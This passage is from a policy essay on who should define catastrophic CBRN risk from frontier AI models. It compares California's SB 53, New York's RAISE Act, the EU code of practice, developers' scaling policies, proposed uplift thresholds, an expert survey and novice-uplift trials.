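The statute is clearer about what a model's risk should be compared with, which both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments leave open. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a model that combines facts from many papers either, since nobody has published them in that form. The exclusion will become harder to apply as people post more AI-written text online, because when someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a website, the source could be either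 the website or the chatbot.

"Expert-level assistance" is the weakest part of the definition because it describes the quality of the help rather than how much difference it makes to the person who gets it. Expert advice from a model may add almost nothing for a professor of virology, while a model with the knowledge of a good laboratory technician could make far more difference to a beginner, even though its help might not count as expert-level. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons fits the beginner's case better because it concerns people with a basic technical background.

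### What SB 53 leaves to the company

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what large developers have to write about and report. The law does not forbid a company to release a model that poses such a risk. Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore sets how large a disaster a company has to consider, but the company decides what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

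Large developers in California must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards. If governments ever agree on a common weapons threshold, these developers will have to explain what they have done about it.

The main change from the Seoul commitments is the penalty. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes no adequate framework, misleads the public about its compliance, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that it would formalise what many frontier companies already did.

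If California accused a developer under SB 53 of ignoring its own threshold, a judge might have to decide what the developer meant by "significantly help". Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and would first have to find out what happened inside the company. The law makes that somewhat easier by protecting employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation.

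Companies can still change their thresholds, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This is an improvement on the Seoul text, which sets no deadline. However, the 30 days seem to run from the change itself, so a literal reading would let a company raise a threshold, release a model and explain the new threshold weeks later.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave outsiders a larger role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill just before it passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. To meet objections, legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They had also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the one for catastrophic risk. SB 1047,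 a previous bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state board to issue guidance on preventing "unreasonable risks", the phrase the G7 left undefined in the Hiroshima code.

No agency is now responsible for defining "expert-level assistance" more precisely. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the statute's definitions, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

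### New York and Congress

New York's legislature originally set a higher casualty threshold than California's. The first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act concerned "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts this term with California's "catastrophic risk". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a chapter amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the amendment as the final version. It replaced the original text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The change from at least 100 people to more than 50 seems to have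 been made to match California, not in response to new evidence about weapons.

New York also lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' framework duties as identical, but New York's wording is slightly stricter because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and could probably require fuller descriptions of thresholds, though the act leaves developers to set them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

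By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden either state's law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so that could change quickly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions that President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Members of Congress had also drafted bills to override state laws. One, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

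Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would go further, overriding state AI laws but also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Federal officials would then have to decide for themselves when a model is unsafe, which neither California nor New York has asked its officials to do. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of American rules to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

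### The EU's version of "barriers to entry"

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with it. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The description of CBRN risk in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* resembles the Hiroshima item, which took "lower barriers to entry" from the White House. The EU version covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". The word "significantly" excludes trivial help. The reference to impact clearly covers trained weapons scientists, who face few barriers but might do more damage with a model's help. The description also includes accidents, materials, and the release and distribution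 of weapons, and its list of activities has no missing commas.

The EU code also requires more of a company than the Hiroshima code does. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and for each it must define tiers based on what a model can do. These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The company must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The signatory still chooses where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, though it must justify its choices. The code also doesn't define "significantly". The AI Office can enforce the underlying law for new models from August 2026 and for existing ones a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version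 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic risk" at one company

A statutory definition doesn't automatically replace the one in a company's own policy. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning "rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". A nerve agent attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not in Anthropic's sense, which is limited to the most severe harms.

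Anthropic addresses the legal definition in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It says the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and has its own tiers for judging what a model can do. California's definition therefore requires Anthropic to address radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company has dropped from its own policy.

The state can fine a company for failing to comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's. A seriously misleading statement about that policy might still be illegal, because SB 53 bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework, since the policy can then go beyond the law or concentrate on the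 dangers the company considers worst. But a company could also put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy because no court will enforce them there.

### Whether fines reward vague drafting

The OECD's listing rules already give companies a reason to be vague, and fines strengthen it. If a developer had set a numerical limit on how much a model may help novices with a specified laboratory task, the Attorney General could prove a violation from the trial results alone. If it had promised only to avoid "significant" help, the state would have to persuade a judge that the help was significant, while the company's lawyers argued that the task was only one small part of making a weapon. Most companies' thresholds were vague before they faced fines, and fines could make them vaguer.

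Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. In California, a framework without thresholds does not comply with the law, and a developer could be fined for publishing one. A large developer must also summarise the results of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Readers can then compare even a vague threshold with those results and ask why the company thought them acceptable.

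This reply is only partly convincing for California, where a company has to describe how it "approaches" defining its thresholds and a few general paragraphs might be enough. New York's "in detail" wording gives its Attorney General a better argument against such a text. The EU code deals with the problem most directly, because it requires tiers to be measurable. A signatory that wrote only "significant help", with no test for when a model had reached that point, would struggle to meet this requirement.

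The small fines also weaken the objection. A million dollars is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the fine gives a company little financial reason either to blur its promises or to keep them. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more. The independent audits that California's legislators dropped would have done more to discourage vague wording, because auditors would have had to report when they could not tell whether a company had kept a promise.

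## Should developers be the ones to define the danger?

Even the laws that now enforce companies' safety frameworks leave developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous. One argument for this is that developers can update their documents faster than governments can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the G7 has not corrected a missing comma in the Hiroshima code since 2023.

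The tests need the quickest updates, because questions that only the best models could answer in 2024 may be easy for every new model two years later. But the number of deaths that would make an attack intolerable doesn't depend on the latest model, so governments could fix that part of a definition for years and let developers update the tests. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung similarly argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on risk can outlast particular safety measures, because companies remain free to find new ways of staying below it.

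Developers also know their models best. They can test a model before release with its safeguards off, and later see how people use it. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that governments have the information on how many people want such weapons, how competent those people are, and where society is vulnerable. A developer that sets a weapons threshold alone has to guess who would misuse its model.

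### What a public definition would give away

If a government published a list of the laboratory skills it most feared a model might teach, it would also be telling terrorists which skills to learn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call information that may be harmful to share an "information hazard". They add that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or weapons treaties.

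Developers have good reason to keep test questions and lists of worrying capabilities secret, but they can safely publish which harm they mean, what kind of user they have in mind and what they are comparing against.

Developers also don't have to be the only ones who know the secrets. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of its employees. If 200 employees can read these reports, a few officials with security clearance probably could too. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so a government would need to limit the number of officials and vet them well.

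### Rival definitions and moving baselines

When nobody knows the right threshold, it may help to have several proposals, so that critics can compare them and companies can copy the best. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares some of its models with those of 2023. Either baseline is better than one with no date, and a regulator could now choose between them.

But developers' definitions are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. Vague wording makes comparison even harder. Stelling and colleagues call one company's references to "acceptable" risk "vague and discretionary".

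Measuring a model's risk against competitors' models causes the most trouble. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with a search engine, and every company allows a new model to raise the success rate by up to five percentage points over the best rival model. After five releases that each add the full five points, 30% of novices succeed, six times the original rate, yet no company has crossed its threshold. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

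European transport regulators use a rule that looks similar, called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the state of the art. This works when existing systems are safe, because the rule becomes stricter as they improve, but with AI it becomes looser with each more capable model.

Companies can fairly reply that if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and may send customers to a careless rival. That is a good reason to consider how much risk a model adds, but the total risk still matters. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other developers' models already make possible. This makes the total risk visible, but no company can do much to reduce it alone. Koessler, Schuett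 and Anderljung warn that if thresholds took competitors' expected models into account, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### Conflicts of interest

A company that sets a strict threshold may have to delay its own product. Its defenders can reply that it has every reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would ruin it. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a pandemic could cost the public far more than that.

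Developers would still have a conflict of interest if someone else set the threshold. If a regulator set a limit of one in 10,000 and a company's first estimate came to two in 10,000, the company would be tempted to revise its assumptions until the estimate fell. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest making this harder by involving outside assessors and asking each to judge only one stage of an attack, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

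Governments have conflicts of interest too. They may want their national AI companies to beat foreign competitors, and some have weapons programmes. But in many countries, a government that set a threshold would have to answer to voters or courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners.

Outsiders also struggle to check a company's threshold, because they usually don't have the unfiltered model or the sensitive test questions. When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, it promises to remove only what the law requires and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Such a review could let people with no financial interest in the company expose a weak definition, but the company would still decide whether to change it.

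### Countries without a say

The G7 has seven member countries, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments are based in six countries. People everywhere use the models, and a contagious disease released in one country could spread to all the others.

Countries also differ in how much harm they can bear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gives this as a reason not to let industry set the limits. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A threshold of $1 billion in damage, for example, suits California much better than Malawi.

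But a negotiation among all countries might never end. Even the 27 governments at Seoul did not produce the shared thresholds they had planned. A smaller group could set thresholds first and reduce the unfairness by measuring harm in deaths and injuries instead of dollars, and by asking public health officials from poorer countries how large an outbreak their hospitals could handle.

### A limit on risk or a limit on capability

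Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, with capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do.

Suppose a government sets a risk threshold by borrowing a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people is unacceptable. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will attempt an attack on that scale. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without a company's AI model and a three in 100,000 chance with it. The model therefore adds 20 × 2/100,000, or four in 10,000, to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which is four times the limit. If a filter blocks 90% of the added help, the increase falls to 0.4 in 10,000 and the company may release the model.

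The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With two groups instead of 20, the model would be below the limit even without a filter, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

A capability threshold avoids that guess. Suppose the threshold is a rise of at least 25 percentage points in novices' success at a harmless stand-in task, compared with using a web search. In a trial, 8 of 40 novices succeed with the search (20%) and 20 of 40 with the model (50%). The gain is 30 points, so the model has crossed the threshold, regardless of how many terrorists there are or how good its filter is. But the trial doesn't show how much danger the model adds to the world.

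Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. In their example, a limit of one in 10,000 is split among 20 groups, so the model may raise each group's chance by 0.5 in 100,000, from 1 to 1.5. Experts would then have to judge which capabilities would raise it that much. Companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because they can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks. The researchers want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

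Regulators could not simply copy a figure from another industry, because the acceptable yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They would also have to decide whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A government that set a limit of one in 10,000 for each of the four CBRN categories would accept about four times as much risk as one that applied the same figure to all four together.

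### The Berkeley figures

The Berkeley researchers propose actual numbers for CBRN weapons. They consider a model's risk intolerable if the model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. A model meets that description if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
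- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attacker's plan by at least 25 points out of 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

A model that raised novices' success rate from 20% to 30% would fail the first test. If experts succeeded 40% of the time, it would pass the third, because the novices would have closed half the gap with experts.

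These thresholds are set below the point at which a non-expert performs like an expert, to leave a margin of safety. The researchers also think that some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can often get around them.

The first test is too lenient where success is rare. A model that raised an attacker's chance from 1% to 20% would make success twenty times as likely and still pass, because the gain is only 19 percentage points. The researchers describe the figure of 25 as roughly equivalent to a warning line that Anthropic had used. Even a proposal from outside the industry relied on a developer's number, which supports the argument that developers have the most relevant experience. But once outsiders have published such a number, a developer can no longer quietly change it.

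### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set thresholds and how. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

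| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of all 98 statements, participants gave the lowest rating to leaving thresholds to companies alone. They gave the highest (1.56) to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Support was weaker for the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, which averaged 0.62, and about a third of those who rated it were neutral.

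Participants from companies were more cautious about outside involvement. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the proposal that a company should notify an independent public body if its model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

The survey measures opinion among people who already work on AI policy or research. Two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the results don't represent opinion in the countries left out of the Hiroshima and Seoul texts. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Still, the gap between −1.43 and 1.08 is too large to attribute to wording alone.

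At least one developer, Anthropic, partly agrees. It writes that the best way to implement its safety recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It reasons, sensibly, that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic would also benefit, since such a system would bind its less careful competitors. Its proposal leaves open who would choose the capability thresholds, and for now its own executives decide whether its arguments are adequate.

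### Can anyone measure uplift well enough?

A threshold for uplift set by outsiders is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial on this question. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks related to making a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers.

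Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the likelihood of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

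Whether the trial is precise enough depends on the threshold. It is easily large enough to show that these models did not raise completion of the whole sequence by the 25 points in the Berkeley proposal. The result for growing cells is less clear. With AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% without it, a gain of about 14 points with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 29. When the estimate is below the threshold but the top of the interval is above it, as here, the Berkeley researchers advise running a larger trial.

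Trials have to be much larger to detect small gains in rare successes. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 45% needs about 55 people in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 435. Testing people on a computer is easier than testing them in a laboratory, but the samples can still be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 10 people without a science or technology background for its written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 people with such a background for its longer computing tasks.

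Written tests of the models are quicker, but they can mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also describe one recent trial in which AI helped substantially with stand-in tasks, and earlier trials in which it helped little or not at all. Hong and colleagues saw part of the reason for this gap in their laboratory, where novices struggled to get accurate answers and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

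Even a good trial doesn't measure a real attack, because the legal limits lead researchers to use harmless stand-in tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the relevant data is classified and that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

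So testers can detect large gains on individual tasks, but not yet a modest rise in the chance of a rare attack. Their results are strong enough to support a threshold that triggers closer examination, but not one that automatically bans a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest, for example, that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its regulator, which might then have the power to veto a release.

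### Public rules and secret tests

A middle course would divide the job of defining the danger among governments, developers and bodies with security clearance. Governments would publish the level of harm that counts (for example, an attack that could kill 1,000 people), the kind of user to assume (someone with an undergraduate science degree and a year to prepare) and the baseline for comparison (the information available at the end of 2022). A cleared body, such as a government AI institute working with weapons specialists, would choose the agents, tasks and pass marks and keep them secret. Developers would run most of the tests, and the cleared body would repeat some of them.

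Under this approach, developers could still update their methods quickly, and attackers would still not get a list of what to learn. Companies could no longer choose a flattering comparison, and secret questions would make it harder to train a model just to pass the test.

The public would have to trust a pass mark it could not see. Security-cleared bodies in several countries could reduce that problem by testing the same model separately and publishing whether they agreed, though this would still favour countries with the money and expertise to run such a body. The experts in the Oxford survey were also neutral, on average, about governments and companies sharing the job. In the example they saw, governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. They might prefer a broader panel to choose the harm, the user and the comparison, since those choices are mostly about values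 and don't require access to secrets.

California has already defined some of the public part by setting a level of harm and excluding publicly available information. Its legislators could also specify the kind of user, fix a date for the comparison and authorize a security-cleared body to set the tests.
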